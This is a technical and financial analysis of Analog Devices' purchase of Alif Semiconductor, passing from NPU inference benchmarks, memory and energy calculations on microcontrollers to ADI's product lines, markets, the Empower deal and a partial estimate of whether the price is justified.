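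The developer builds the compiled network into the device's program, along with a small library that runs it. On the chip, the library prepares the input and starts the NPU, which sends the core an interrupt when it finishes. Meanwhile, the core can sleep or calculate the audio features for the next slice of sound. Arm's *Run MNIST on an Alif E8 Ensemble DevKit using ExecuTorch and Ethos-U85* shows developers these steps with a network that recognises handwritten digits.

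The weights can stay in MRAM or flash, but the intermediate results need SRAM. The chip can overwrite each result as soon as no later layer needs it. In the DS-CNN, each 64-channel result takes 125 × 64 = 8,000 bytes, so a layer's input and output together take 16,000 bytes. That easily fits in the memory of the E8's slower M55.

Image networks need more memory. For Arm's example, a network that detects people, Vela reports 73 KB of SRAM and 264 KB of flash. If the designer can spare only 60 KB of SRAM, Vela can split the picture into stripes and take each stripe through several layers before starting the next stripe. The chip then doesn't have to hold a whole intermediate picture, but it has to read some weights more than once.

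### Operations that the NPU cannot run

Vela leaves unsupported operations unchanged, and the processor core runs them using an ordinary software library. The network still gives the right answer, so a developer may not notice the problem until the product runs slowly. Alif Semiconductor's *KWS on MCU and NPU* warns customers about this and recommends tracking how much of each network runs on the core.

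Even a small part of a network that the NPU can't run can take up most of the running time. Suppose the NPU is 100 times as fast as the core and can run the parts of a network that account for 90% of the core's time. Those parts now take 0.9% of the original time, but the rest still takes 10%, so the whole network runs only about nine times as fast.

Other chips also lack support for some operations. When Millar, Huang and colleagues compared several small NPUs in *Benchmarking Ultra-Low-Power µNPUs* (2025), they had to move the last step of some networks to the processor core because NXP's NPU did not support it. The MAX78000 accepts two-dimensional filters of only 1 × 1 or 3 × 3 positions, so it could not run the DS-CNN's first layer, which uses 4 × 10 filters, without changes to the network.

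### Why memory can matter more than arithmetic

A multiplier can't start until both of its numbers arrive. In each pointwise layer of the DS-CNN, the NPU uses every weight 125 times and every input 64 times, so it does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it fetches. An Ethos-U55 with 128 multipliers needs at least 4,000 clock cycles for the layer's 512,000 MACs, but only 1,000 cycles to read the 8,000 input bytes, because it can read 8 bytes per cycle from SRAM.

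A depthwise layer has the same amount of input but only 72,000 MACs. The arithmetic would take 563 cycles, but reading the input still takes 1,000, so the multipliers have to wait for data, and doubling their number would not make the layer faster.

Arm compiled the same network in two ways. The version optimised for speed took 649,597 cycles, and the version optimised for low SRAM use took 1,111,167. The low-SRAM version moved a quarter less data in total but read 2.6 times as much from the slower memory that holds the weights. At 500 MHz, it read about 530 million bytes a second from that memory. Arm's sample settings assume flash that delivers about 500 million bytes a second, so the NPU probably spent most of its time waiting for weights.

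*Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (2026) isolates the effect of memory on a chip without an NPU. Moving a network's intermediate results from internal to external memory made an inference take 1.68 times as long and use 1.36 times as much energy above idle, although the arithmetic was identical.

### An ideal time and a measured one

An NPU's peak rate is its MACs per cycle multiplied by its clock frequency. The smaller U55 on the E8 performs 128 MACs per cycle at 160 MHz, or 20.48 billion a second. At this rate, the DS-CNN's 2.66 million MACs would take 0.13 milliseconds (ms). The larger U55 would take 0.026 ms.

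Real inferences take much longer. Alif Semiconductor measured a larger keyword network, MicroNet Medium, at 15.9 ms on the smaller U55 and 6.8 ms on the larger one. Alif does not give the number of MACs, but it is possible to calculate an upper limit. *MicroNets* gives the network's size as 163 KB, so it has at most about 163,000 weights. If its input has 490 numbers, like the DS-CNN's, a convolutional layer can use each weight at most 490 times. That makes no more than 80 million MACs, which would take the smaller U55 3.9 ms at its peak rate, so the NPU ran at less than a quarter of that rate. The true number of MACs is probably much lower, so the NPU may have run far slower still.

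In Alif's two measurements, the inference took 2.5 million cycles on the smaller U55 and 2.7 million on the larger one, which has twice as many multipliers. The extra multipliers did not help, which suggests that a shortage of them isn't the cause. Slow MRAM can't be the main cause either, because reading all the weights from it would take only about 0.15 ms, and the MRAM's speed would not rise with the core's clock.

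The time varies with the clock frequency of the processor core and the circuits around it. The core most likely spent several milliseconds preparing data, starting NPU jobs or running operations that the NPU did not support. Better software might remove part of this delay. *KWS on MCU and NPU* mentions a keyword inference that took only 3.35 ms on a U55, but it does not name the network or the clock frequency.

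The same article shows that calculating the audio features can take longer than inference. It took 14.6 to 21.9 ms, depending on the compiler and its settings, which is more than 80% of the combined time. If a device analyses overlapping seconds of sound, it can keep the features it has already calculated and process only the new slices. The DMA controller can also record one slice while the core processes the previous one and the NPU works on the one before that.

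### What listening costs

For a device that repeats the same task, average power = sleep power + inferences per second × energy per inference. The calculation below uses the following figures:

- The battery holds 2,000 mAh at a constant 3.3 volts, or 23,760 joules, and the device can use all of it. This is an assumption.
- "Sleep" means the E8's listening state from the last section, with the slower M55's clock stopped. It draws 1.5 mA, or about 4.95 milliwatts (mW), not counting the microphone.
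- The device checks for the phrase twice a second, also an assumption.
- Each inference takes 0.14 mJ on the smaller U55 or 1.27 mJ on the M55 alone. These are Alif's measurements for MicroNet Medium, and they cover only the energy above the chip's idle level.
- Calculating the audio features takes 22 ms at 3.4 mW, or 0.075 mJ. The time is near the top of Alif's range, and the power assumes that the core works as hard as it does when it runs the network.

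With the NPU, the chip draws an average of 4.95 + 2 × (0.14 + 0.075), or about 5.4 mW, and the battery lasts 51 days, compared with 7.6 mW and 36 days without it. The NPU cuts the energy of each inference to a ninth, but the battery lasts only 1.4 times as long because most of the energy goes into keeping the chip ready to listen.

The alternative is to send the sound to a server. The energy a radio uses per bit varies a lot with distance and protocol, so the table uses assumed values of 25 billionths of a joule per bit for an efficient short-range radio and 100 billionths for a less efficient one. It excludes the energy needed to keep the connection open and compress the sound.

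| Design | Average power (mW) | Battery life (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Listening state only | 5.0 | 56 |
| Keyword network on the NPU | 5.4 | 51 |
| Keyword network on the M55 alone | 7.6 | 36 |
| Raw sound, efficient radio | 11.4 | 24 |
| Raw sound, less efficient radio | 30.6 | 9 |
| Sound compressed to an eighth, efficient radio | 5.8 | 48 |
| Sound compressed to an eighth, less efficient radio | 8.2 | 34 |

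Local inference clearly uses less energy than sending raw sound, but only slightly less than sending compressed sound over an efficient radio. The saving is larger for images. A greyscale image of 192 × 192 pixels has about 295,000 bits and would take 7.4 mJ to send over the efficient radio. Alif measured 0.27 mJ for detecting objects in an image of that size on the smaller U55.

To make a doorbell listen for a year, a designer first has to reduce the 4.95 mW, for example by using the STOP mode. According to Alif Semiconductor, MountAIn's solar-powered IBEX device wakes the chip in stages and uses the faster part only for samples that need a larger network.

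### Independent tests of Alif's chip

In *Evaluating the Energy Efficiency of NPU-Accelerated Machine Learning Inference on Embedded Microcontrollers*, Fanariotis, Orphanoudakis and Fotopoulos (2025) ran six networks on a development board with Alif's E7, first using the Cortex-M55 alone and then adding the Ethos-U55 NPU. The chip raised the voltage on one of its pins during each inference so that an external meter could record exactly that period, and the researchers subtracted the idle power. The table converts their energy figures to millijoules, and its last column gives the share of cycles in which the NPU was active.

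| Network | Time, M55 alone (ms) | Time, with NPU (ms) | Energy, M55 alone (mJ) | Energy, with NPU (mJ) | NPU active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 3.22 | 5.16 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 5.1% |
| MiniResNet | 47.1 | 5.08 | 2.65 | 0.21 | 49.5% |
| FD-MobileNet | 73.9 | 10.68 | 4.46 | 0.50 | 49.7% |
| MobileNetV2 | 320 | 8 | 21.4 | 0.40 | 99.9% |
| TinyYolo | 10,589 | 83.6 | 690 | 5.04 | 100% |
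| SSD-MobileNet | did not run | 10.65 | did not run | 0.50 | 49.8% |

TinyYolo, which finds objects in pictures, ran 127 times as fast with the NPU and used 137 times less energy. (The paper gives 143, but its energy figures work out to 137.) A camera could analyse about 12 pictures a second with the NPU, compared with one every ten seconds without it.

The small digit network, by contrast, was slower on the NPU and used more energy. Fanariotis and colleagues attribute this to the fixed overhead of starting the NPU, and they recommend running very small networks on the core. Judging by their cycle counts, though, much of the overhead probably came from the test software. The NPU was active for about 38,000 cycles with the digit network and 366,000 with MiniResNet, yet both runs took about 739,000 cycles in total. FD-MobileNet and SSD-MobileNet each took almost exactly twice as many. The program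 seems to have been waiting for a fixed interval to end.

TinyYolo's cycle count and running time imply a clock speed of about 400 MHz. At that speed, the NPU was active for only 0.1 ms on the digit network, compared with 3.22 ms on the core. The rest of the NPU's 5.16 ms total was overhead. Removing most of it would probably make the NPU worthwhile for small networks too, but a customer who doesn't tune carefully may get a similar result.

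### The MAX78000 and other chips

Millar and colleagues compared the MAX78000 with a Himax chip that has a U55, and with other chips with and without NPUs. They set nearly all the chips to 100 MHz, ran 8-bit versions of five networks and measured each stage separately. The table shows their results for ResidualNet, an image network. These results include starting the NPU and loading the network.

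| Chip | NPU | Total time (ms) | Inferences per mJ | Idle power (mW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADI MAX78000 | ADI's own | 29.6 | 1.24 | 13 |
| NXP MCXN947 | NXP's own | 14.2 | 1.97 | 24 |
| Himax WE2 | Arm Ethos-U55 | 11.1 | 0.85 | 89 |
| GreenWaves GAP8 | GreenWaves' own | 51.1 | 0.17 | 34 |
| ST STM32H7A3 | none | about 282 | 0.06 | 38 |

The MAX78000 was the most energy-efficient chip on three of the five networks, and NXP's chip was the most efficient on the other two. ADI's accelerator took 2.9 ms for the inference itself, compared with 8.3 ms for the U55. It lost this advantage because the chip first had to copy the network and its input into the accelerator's memory, which took 26.5 ms, or 90% of the total time.

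A device that always runs the same network could leave the weights in place and load only new inputs, so the test understates how well the MAX78000 would perform in a product like the doorbell. But a device that switches between several networks would have to load weights at each switch, and the accelerator can hold only 442 KB of them. Alif's larger chips have several megabytes of memory that the NPU can use directly.

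The energy figures are also of little use for judging Alif. The Himax chip draws 89 mW even when idle, which adds to the energy measured for every inference. ResidualNet's inference stage took 0.91 mJ on the U55 and 0.14 mJ on ADI's accelerator, a nearly sevenfold difference. Without the idle energy, the figures were about 0.17 mJ and 0.10 mJ, less than a twofold difference.

In tests by Millar and colleagues, ADI's accelerator, rated at 30 billion operations a second, ran networks faster than a U55. This surprised the researchers because they put the U55's rate at 512 billion, but that figure must be wrong. Arm says the largest U55 reaches 256 billion operations a second at 500 MHz, which means at most 51 billion at the test's 100 MHz. The researchers' broader conclusion, that peak rates are a poor guide to real speed, is consistent with Alif's own measurements.

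*Ultra-Low Power Keyword Spotting at the Edge* (Ulkar and Okman, 2021), written by two ADI employees, describes a network designed for the MAX78000. The network recognised 12 classes with 96.3% accuracy and used 0.251 mJ per inference. Comparing this figure with Alif's 0.14 mJ can't show which chip is more efficient, because Alif used a different network and counted only the energy above idle.

### Keyword results from other makers

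*Implementing Keyword Spotting on the MCXN947 Microcontroller with Integrated NPU* reports that NXP's NPU ran a keyword inference in 3.8 ms, compared with 228 ms on the same chip's processor core, a 59-fold speedup. *End-to-End Efficiency in Keyword Spotting* (2025) tested three STMicroelectronics chips on the whole task, including the audio features. It scored them on energy multiplied by time, which penalizes slow chips as well as power-hungry ones, and the chip with an NPU did best. On the two chips without one, the DS-CNN was the worst choice. Networks that slide their filters only along the time axis were more efficient, so choosing a suitable network can save energy without new hardware.

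MLPerf Tiny, run by the industry group MLCommons, comes closest to a common test. Participants run the same tasks under the same rules, and a network that detects keywords must reach at least 90% accuracy, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*. The round announced in September 2025 had 70 results from four participants: Kai Jiang, Qualcomm, STMicroelectronics and Syntiant (MLCommons, 2025). Neither Alif nor ADI took part, so their chips can't be compared directly with the ones tested.

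STMicroelectronics' *Latest MLPerf Tiny benchmark results* (2025) reports more than 48 keyword inferences a second on a low-power microcontroller without an NPU. That is about 21 ms each, fast enough for a doorbell that checks twice a second. In an earlier round of the benchmark, Syntiant's NDP120, a specialised sound chip, took 1.8 ms and used 0.05 mJ per inference, according to Cadence. At a lower voltage and clock frequency, it took 4.3 ms but used only 0.035 mJ.

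The 2025 round added a test in which the device listens for a wake word in a continuous audio stream. This is closer to real use because it includes waking up, taking in the sound and calculating the features. Syntiant (2025) says the NDP120 used the least energy and had the highest throughput in this test, and was busy only about 2% of the time at 50 MHz. A specialised chip like this may be a better choice than one of Alif's for a product that only has to recognise a few words.

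### What Alif compares its chips with

Alif has advertised speed gains from about 20-fold to 800-fold. Most of the difference comes from the choice of task and baseline.

| Claimed gain in speed | Task | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 21× | MicroNet Medium on the smaller U55 | The M55 on the same chip |
| 28.9× | Another keyword network, 2021 demonstration | The M55 on the same chip |
| 75.2× | MobileNetV2, 2021 demonstration | The M55 on the same chip |
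| 163× | Speech recognition on the larger U55 | The M55 on the same chip |
| 100× | A convolutional network, 0.78 ms against 74 ms | A Cortex-M7, an older Arm core, at a similar clock frequency |
| 740× | Object detection | 74× over its own M55, multiplied by 10 for older cores |
| 800× | Not stated | An older Arm core without an NPU |

The comparisons with the M55 are believable. Fanariotis and colleagues found similar gains of 7 to 127 times for all but the smallest network they could run both ways. The absolute times are less consistent. Alif Semiconductor gives 8 ms for MobileNetV2 in a 2021 demonstration and 20.1 ms in a table on the same page. The two tests may have used different versions of the network or different memory settings.

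The 740-fold claim is weaker. Alif Semiconductor measured a 74-fold gain over its own core, then multiplied it by ten because it considers this core ten times as fast as those in traditional microcontrollers. Arm estimates that, at equal clock frequencies, the M55 is eight times as fast as a Cortex-M4 and four times as fast as a Cortex-M7. Those factors would make the gain about 590-fold or 300-fold, respectively. The 800-fold figure comes from Arm, which Alif Semiconductor credited when repeating it.

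A manufacturer that still uses an old core may well see gains of several hundred times. But these figures barely help a manufacturer choose between Alif and another current chip with an NPU, because the other chip would also be far faster than an old core.

### Language models

Arm demonstrated the newer Ethos-U85 by using it to write children's stories with an open-source version of Llama 2, a language model originally from Meta. Arm ran the design on an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip on which engineers test designs before manufacturing them. The FPGA ran at only 32 MHz, but the model produced 7.5 to 8 word pieces a second, about as fast as people read, while using a quarter of the NPU's computing capacity. Arm expected a finished chip to be up to ten times as fast.

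Memory would probably limit how fast the chip generates text. A common open-source Llama 2 model for children's stories has about 15 million weights. At 8 bits each, the weights would not fit in the E8's MRAM or its SRAM alone, so the chip might have to read them from external memory. Reading them through one of the E8's external memory ports at 800 million bytes a second would limit the model to about 53 word pieces a second. Storing the weights in 4 bits would double that limit.

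Alif later ran language models on its own chips. Its *Benchmark results from Alif’s latest GenAI MCUs* (2025) is the source of the 36 mW figure in the last section. The energy a story takes also depends on how fast the chip produces text. If it produced 8 word pieces a second, the speed of Arm's demonstration, each piece would take 4.5 mJ. A story of 200 pieces would then use 0.9 joules, less than 1/25,000 of the energy in the doorbell's battery.

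In October 2025, Arm showed two generative applications on an E8 at a conference for users of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. One wrote children's stories in response to pictures, and the other turned speech into text in real time, according to Alif Semiconductor. The speech application is probably more useful for a commercial device. A model with around 15 million weights can write a simple story, but it stores far too little information to hold a useful conversation with a visitor at the door.

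## What Alif adds to Analog Devices' products

Sales to industrial companies made up 49% of ADI's revenue in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, according to LSEG's *Q3 2026 Analog Devices Inc Earnings Call* (2026). A factory owner is more likely to want a warning that a motor is about to fail than a chip that writes stories, which few of ADI's customers need. A monitor that gives this warning uses almost every kind of part that ADI sells.

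### A vibration monitor, from sensor to action

Suppose a motor turns 25 times a second on a ball bearing, which has two rings with balls rolling between them. The outer ring, which stands still, has a small pit. Each ball that rolls over the pit strikes its edge and makes the metal ring like a bell. The rate of these impacts depends on the bearing's shape:

impacts per second = (number of balls ÷ 2) × turns per second × (1 − ball diameter ÷ diameter of the circle through the balls' centres)

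With nine balls, each a fifth as wide as that circle, the result is 4.5 × 25 × 0.8 = 90 impacts a second. The ringing after each impact is much faster, typically several thousand vibrations a second.

An accelerometer on the motor's housing turns this movement into a voltage. ADI sells one that produces about 40 millivolts per g, the acceleration due to gravity. Early damage might cause a vibration of only 0.05 g, or 2 millivolts. An amplifier makes this voltage ten times larger, and a filter removes frequencies above 8,000 vibrations a second. A 16-bit converter with a range of 3.3 volts measures in steps of 0.05 millivolts, so the amplified signal covers about 400 steps instead of 40. However, the converter can no longer measure vibrations stronger than about 4 g.

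The converter takes 16,000 measurements a second, producing as much data as the doorbell's microphone. The processor isolates the high frequencies of the ringing, tracks how their strength rises and falls, and calculates how often it peaks. Ninety peaks a second point to a fault in the bearing's outer ring. A programmer who knows the motor's speed and the type of bearing can write this test as an ordinary rule. A neural network is more useful when the speed varies, several faults overlap or other machines shake the floor.

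Three high scores in a row might then make the radio send an alert, or make a driver circuit stop the motor.

| Stage | What ADI already sold | What Alif adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Accelerometers | nothing |
| Amplifier and filter | A very wide range | nothing |
| Converter | A very wide range | Built-in converters for less demanding signals |
| Processor and decision | Signal processors, microcontrollers, the MAX78000 | Faster cores, more memory, Arm NPUs, Linux |
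| Radio | Bluetooth microcontrollers, chips for factory sensor networks | Balletto, with an NPU and a radio on one chip |
| Motor control | Driver circuits | nothing |
| Power supply | Regulators and battery monitors | Finer control of power inside the processor |

ADI could therefore supply the whole monitor before it bought Alif. Its Voyager4 evaluation kit combines an accelerometer, a MAX78000 that classifies the vibration, and a Bluetooth microcontroller that sends the alerts. ADI already had the kind of "decision layer" that Peddie wrote it was buying, but Alif's is more capable.

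Whether a customer needs the extra capability depends largely on how often the monitor checks the motor. A bearing usually wears out over weeks, so one check an hour is enough. If the vibration network needs about as much energy as Alif's keyword network, an NPU saves roughly 1.1 millijoules (mJ) per check. An E8 uses 11 to 43 mJ an hour while asleep in STOP mode, so the NPU hardly affects battery life. Processing the data locally is still worthwhile, and an ordinary core can do it, because sending one second of raw data over the efficient radio from the last section would take 6.4 mJ, compared with 0.004 mJ for a 20-byte alert.

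By contrast, a monitor that has to stop a high-speed cutting tool within milliseconds of a breakage must analyse the signal continuously and respond in time. An NPU and a processor core with predictable timing are much more valuable for that job.

### ADI's earlier processors

ADI has sold digital signal processors for decades, which are chips designed to filter long streams of numbers and find the frequencies in them. The company also made small microcontrollers with precise converters on the same chip, mainly for measuring instruments.

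ADI's 2021 purchase of Maxim Integrated gave it a much broader range of microcontrollers, including low-power and Bluetooth models. These were a small part of the all-stock deal, which valued the combined company at more than $68 billion, according to Converge Digest. ADI's best-known edge AI chip, the MAX78000, also came from Maxim, which launched it in October 2020 while the merger was awaiting regulatory approval.

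The MAX78000's accelerator consists of 64 small processors, each with its own memory for weights and data. ADI later added the MAX78002, which can hold about 2 MB of weights, compared with 442 KB on the MAX78000.

ADI had evidently been trying to make its digital chips easier to use well before it bought Alif. In 2024 it released CodeFusion Studio, a free set of programming tools based on Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor. Developers use it to assign a chip's pins, clocks and memory, divide work between its cores, and write and debug programs. Version 2.0, released in November 2025, also lets them import a trained neural network, check whether it fits a particular ADI chip and measure how it runs.

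### What the MAX78000 lacked, and what now overlaps

The MAX78000's main core is a 100 MHz Cortex-M4, an older and much slower design than the E8's cores. The chip has 128 KB of ordinary SRAM and 512 KB of flash for programs. That is enough to classify a vibration, but not to run Linux, drive a detailed display or process images from two large cameras. Its accelerator was designed for convolutional networks and, like the U55, is poorly suited to transformers.

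Its software was also a disadvantage. Developers have to design the network around the accelerator's limits and convert it with tools made only for this family of chips. Vela, by contrast, works with Arm NPUs from many chipmakers, so a company that has already prepared a network for one of them can move it to Alif's chips with fairly little work. The same tools will also make it easier for customers to leave ADI.

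Perhaps the most important difference is Ensemble's range. Customers who outgrew the MAX78002 had no larger Analog Devices chip of the same kind to move to, and Ensemble gives them one. Analog Devices emphasised this when it announced the deal, calling Alif's chips "a scalable platform".

The two companies' products overlap most among the smaller chips. ADI's MAX78002 and Alif's E1C both suit a battery-powered sensor that runs a small neural network, and Alif's Balletto competes with the Bluetooth microcontrollers that ADI got from Maxim. ADI also has two sets of configuration tools. The Zephyr operating system supports chips from both companies, which should make the software easier to combine, but their neural accelerators still need different compilers.

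ADI's own accelerator was faster than a U55 at the inference stage in the tests by Millar and colleagues, which gives ADI a technical reason to keep it. But maintaining two designs is expensive, and Arm spreads the cost of developing its NPUs across many licensees. ADI will probably put most new work into Alif's line and keep selling the existing MAX chips for years because industrial customers depend on them.

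### What "Physical Intelligence" means

Analog Devices applies its term Physical Intelligence to systems that work locally and "reason from signals such as motion, sound, vibration, radio waves, and thermodynamics". (A robotics company in San Francisco also goes by the name Physical Intelligence.)

Running the neural network on the device is a design choice that measurably affects energy use and delay. ADI's announcement also mentions sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors to reach one estimate or decision. In the motor monitor, strong vibration with a normal motor current might indicate a bearing fault, while a rise in both might mean that the motor is overloaded. Alif's larger chips have enough inputs and memory to run such a combined network, perhaps with a camera as well.

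Vincent Roche, ADI's chief executive, also described the next stage of AI as "embodied and deterministic". Engineers can test whether response times are deterministic, and the M55's tightly coupled memory helps to make them so. The claim is much weaker when applied to decisions. A quantised network on a chip always gives the same output for the same input, but no two recordings of a motor are identical, and the network can still be wrong about a recording that differs from its training data.

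The rest is mostly marketing. In practice, Physical Intelligence is ADI's name for edge AI that works on sensor data. A network that scores a bearing 0.94 for damage does not "reason" in any ordinary sense. ADI set no power, delay or reliability threshold that a system must meet to qualify, and the MAX78000 already fitted the definition.

On ADI's August call, three weeks before the Alif announcement, Roche divided AI into two generations, according to LSEG's transcript. The first runs mainly in data centres. The second will reach the physical world through robots, digital health and self-driving vehicles, and Roche thought it might be "the bigger prize" for ADI. Alif's chips belong to this second generation.

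### The seven markets

Analog Devices said the deal would expand its opportunities in seven markets: industrial, data centre infrastructure, defence, energy, robotics, digital health and wearables. Cars are not on the list, although carmakers brought in 25% of its revenue that summer and Roche had just named "autonomous mobility" as part of AI's second generation. The company did not explain the omission. Carmakers require long and expensive qualification tests, so Alif's current chips may not be ready for use in cars.

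Alif's chips are best suited to industrial equipment. They can easily analyse vibration, sound and small images, and ADI already has industrial customers. Energy is also a good fit. ADI sells circuits that monitor electricity grids and manage large batteries, and even a small Alif chip can analyse the voltage on a power line, because it changes slowly compared with sound. Utilities will probably keep using fixed rules to decide when to disconnect a line, because engineers can work out in advance exactly what a rule will do. But a neural network could run alongside those rules and give earlier warnings.

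Wearables are also a good fit, as the Halo glasses suggest. In digital health, the computation is often even easier. A heart monitor that takes 250 measurements a second, at 16 bits each, produces only 4,000 bits a second, 1/64 as much data as the microphone. Proving to doctors and regulators that the device works is the hard part, and a better chip does little to speed that up.

Alif's chips are a good fit for only some of the computing in a robot. One could monitor a joint, interpret data from touch sensors in a hand or stop a motor when something is in the way. It could not run the large models that now plan many robots' movements. A model with a billion weights at 8 bits each takes up 1 GB, about 65 times the E8's MRAM and SRAM combined. But a robot has many joints and may need a small processor at each one, so ADI could sell several chips per robot.

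In "data center infrastructure", Alif's chips could detect a failing pump or fan, or help control the lasers in optical connections, for which ADI already sells timing, power and monitoring parts. Conventional control programs do most of this work well, and ADI has not shown how much a neural network would improve it. Alif's chips will not run chatbots in data centers, because a modern data center accelerator performs several thousand trillion operations a second, roughly ten thousand times as many as an E8.

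Defence is the hardest market to judge. Radar is one of ADI's strengths, but a converter that takes a billion 16-bit measurements a second produces 2 billion bytes every second, more than the E8's two external memory ports can carry together. Another chip would have to reduce the data before the E8 could process it. The E8 is much better suited to a small camera or a battery-powered sensor that listens for vehicles. Military buyers care at least as much about temperature limits, security and decades of supply as about inference speed.

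### Selling sensing and processing together

A customer who buys the whole signal chain from one company can start with a tested circuit and working software, which may save months. If the readings are wrong, the same company is responsible for both the sensor and the processor. The Next Web argues that ADI's fifty years of selling to industrial customers made it a more natural buyer for Alif than a cloud provider. That is probably right, though another microcontroller maker would also have been a natural choice.

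The better technical argument is that ADI can train a network on data from the same parts the customer will use. Two accelerometers can respond differently to the same vibration, so a network trained with one may make more mistakes with the other. ADI can record faulty motors through its own sensor, amplifier and converter, train a network on the recordings and sell it ready for an Alif chip. It can also test how much precision the network needs. If the network makes the same decisions with a 12-bit converter as with a 16-bit one, the customer can use a cheaper part that draws less power.

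ADI's ownership should also ease worries about long-term supply, which may have held Alif back. A factory machine can stay in production for 15 years, and a start-up founded in 2019 could not make a very convincing promise to supply its chip for that long. ADI can, although it still depends on outside suppliers. Few chip factories offer both FD-SOI and MRAM, so moving production elsewhere would be slow.

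But customers choose a microcontroller based on the programs they have already written, the tools their engineers know and how long the supplier will make the chip, and rarely because of the sensor beside it. If switching to Alif saved a manufacturer $1 per device on 50,000 devices a year, it would save $100,000 in two years. Paying two engineers to spend six months rewriting and testing the software could easily cost more than that. Alif's Arm cores make switching easier because many rivals use them too, but code for timers, radios and power modes still has to change.

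Customers can also mix suppliers easily because most digital sensors use a few standard connections. An ADI accelerometer works with almost any microcontroller, and an Alif chip with almost any accelerometer. A buyer who wants the cheapest product may take Alif's processor and use its built-in converters instead of buying ADI's. The joint offer is most attractive to small engineering teams and companies with difficult signals, while large manufacturers have the staff to choose each part separately and negotiate its price.

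ADI's experience with Maxim suggests that selling two companies' parts together can work, but slowly. According to StatementDog's *亞德諾半導體 (ADI) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese-language record of ADI's November 2025 earnings call, the extra sales from that merger began in 2024 at tens of millions of dollars. They reached hundreds of millions in 2025, and ADI's target for 2027 is $1 billion. So the first noticeable sales came about three years after the merger closed. ADI decides which sales count as extra, so the totals are hard to check, but the delay is believable because customers usually change parts only when they design a new product. Alif will probably face a similar wait, with a far smaller range of chips to sell.

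Losing Alif's engineers could make that wait longer. Because ADI paid cash, employees who already owned their shares no longer need to stay to benefit from Alif's success, unless part of their payout depends on staying. ADI is also still absorbing Empower Semiconductor, a purchase it completed only four months before Alif's. The two companies work in different fields, so they probably compete more for managers' attention than for engineers.

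In its public statements on the deal, ADI answered these doubts only in general terms. It responded to the preference for familiar software by pointing to the scalable platform, on which it said customers can "quickly build full system solutions". It answered the doubt about mixing vendors by arguing that the combined company could solve a broader range of system-level problems. It did not describe how it would keep Alif's staff or make the integration easier.

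The completion statement in November, as reported by Evertiq, repeated the seven markets and the case for combining the technologies but included no joint chip, sensor kit or release date. It also did not specify whether CodeFusion Studio would support Alif's chips. Shared tools would be fairly cheap to build and an early sign of real integration, while a new chip combining Alif's processors with ADI's best analog circuits would probably take years. Precise analog circuits and dense digital ones often need different manufacturing processes, so ADI may prefer to put two chips in one package.

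### The Empower purchase

Analog Devices (2026) announced in May that it would pay $1.5 billion in cash for Empower, slightly more than the upfront price for Alif. Empower makes voltage regulators and capacitors that sit very close to data-centre processors.

The distance matters because these processors need a very low voltage and a very high current. On the August call, Roche spoke of future processors that would use 6,000 amps at less than 1 volt. The power a conductor wastes as heat equals the current squared times the resistance. At 6,000 amps, a path with a resistance of ten millionths of an ohm wastes 360 watts, which is 7.5% of the 4,800 watts the processor itself uses at 0.8 volts. A regulator beside or inside the processor's package lets electricity travel most of the way at a higher voltage and a much lower current.

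According to LSEG's transcript, Roche said this approach could cut the power used for computing by about 10% to 15% and save roughly $30 million a year in a one-gigawatt data centre. If computing used the whole gigawatt, the two figures would imply an electricity price of only 2.3 to 3.4 cents per kilowatt-hour. The dollar estimate is therefore either conservative compared with the percentage or adjusted for the power used by cooling and other equipment.

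Chips from Empower and Alif would rarely be used in the same product, because Empower's regulators serve processors that draw thousands of amps, while Alif's E8 draws at most about an eighth of an amp. The Next Web's description of the two purchases as a pattern, with one company supplying power to AI hardware and the other doing the computing, is therefore a little misleading.

ADI bought both Empower and Alif to try to sell more of a complete system. Empower extended ADI's power business to the last few millimetres before the processor, and Alif extended its signal chain from data converters to the chips that make decisions using the data. In both cases, ADI bought a young company's design instead of spending years developing its own.

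Empower was easier for ADI to add than Alif. ADI already sold power circuits to data-centre customers, the largest of which can each buy huge numbers of parts. Empower's capacitors were in production, and it was developing its regulators with some of those customers. ADI announced at the start that Empower's chief executive, Tim Phillips, would stay to lead the regulator work. It announced no such role for Alif's founders, and it will have to win many smaller customers for Alif's chips in markets with established microcontroller suppliers.

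ADI's own accounts also showed demand for Empower's kind of product. Data centres provided 80% of its communications revenue in the third quarter, or about $515 million, and its sales of both optical and power products for them had more than doubled in a year. The evidence of demand for Alif's chips is less direct. In late November, Roche said that over two-thirds of ADI's growth in fiscal 2026 came from markets that don't centre on AI (24/7 Wall St., *ADI's fiscal 2026 growth was mostly driven by non-AI markets, CEO says*, 2026). Industrial customers, to whom ADI hopes to sell Alif's chips, were among the main sources of that growth. Their increased purchases of ADI's parts don't show how many of them want a neural network beside the sensor.

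## Whether the price can be justified

Alif was a private company and did not publish its sales, which would be the best evidence of demand for its chips. Public figures therefore can't show whether $1.35 billion was a good price. By a rough estimate based on those figures and the assumptions below, sales of about 100 million chips a year at $4 each would make it a good price.

### Alif's funding and revenue

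Electronic Design puts Alif's funding at more than $70 million. Kleiner Perkins, one of its main investors, gives no total.

The real total may be much higher. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, including design software and office space, a team of 50 would have spent $70 million in under six years, and Alif existed for seven. Masks for new chips would have cost millions more. Alif must have raised more money, paid some of its costs from sales, or stayed very small for years. Kleiner Perkins names six of Alif's people but gives no headcount, so it is hard to tell which.

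ADI paid up to 19 times Alif's reported funding. That was a good result for Alif's investors, but it is little help in judging whether ADI overpaid, because funding measures what a company has spent rather than what it can earn.

Buyers often compare a price with annual revenue instead. The Next Web notes that Alif's revenue is not public, so nobody outside the deal can compute this ratio. If Alif sold 5 million chips a year at $4 each, for example, its revenue would be $20 million and ADI would have paid about 68 times that. If it sold 25 million, also at $4, the ratio would be 13.5.

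24/7 Wall St. put ADI's market value on the morning of 24 November at $183.5 billion, about 12 times its revenue for fiscal 2026. At the same ratio, a price of $1.35 billion would correspond to revenue of $112 million for Alif. Buyers usually pay a higher ratio for a young company because they expect it to grow faster, so Alif's revenue may well have been far below that.

### How many chips would pay for the purchase

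A microcontroller sells for a few dollars, according to The Next Web. The other figures in this calculation are assumptions:

- ADI wants to earn 10% a year on the $1.35 billion, or $135 million before tax.
- The average chip sells for $4.
- The gross margin is 50%. After ADI has paid for manufacturing, packaging, testing and Arm's royalties, it keeps $2 per chip.
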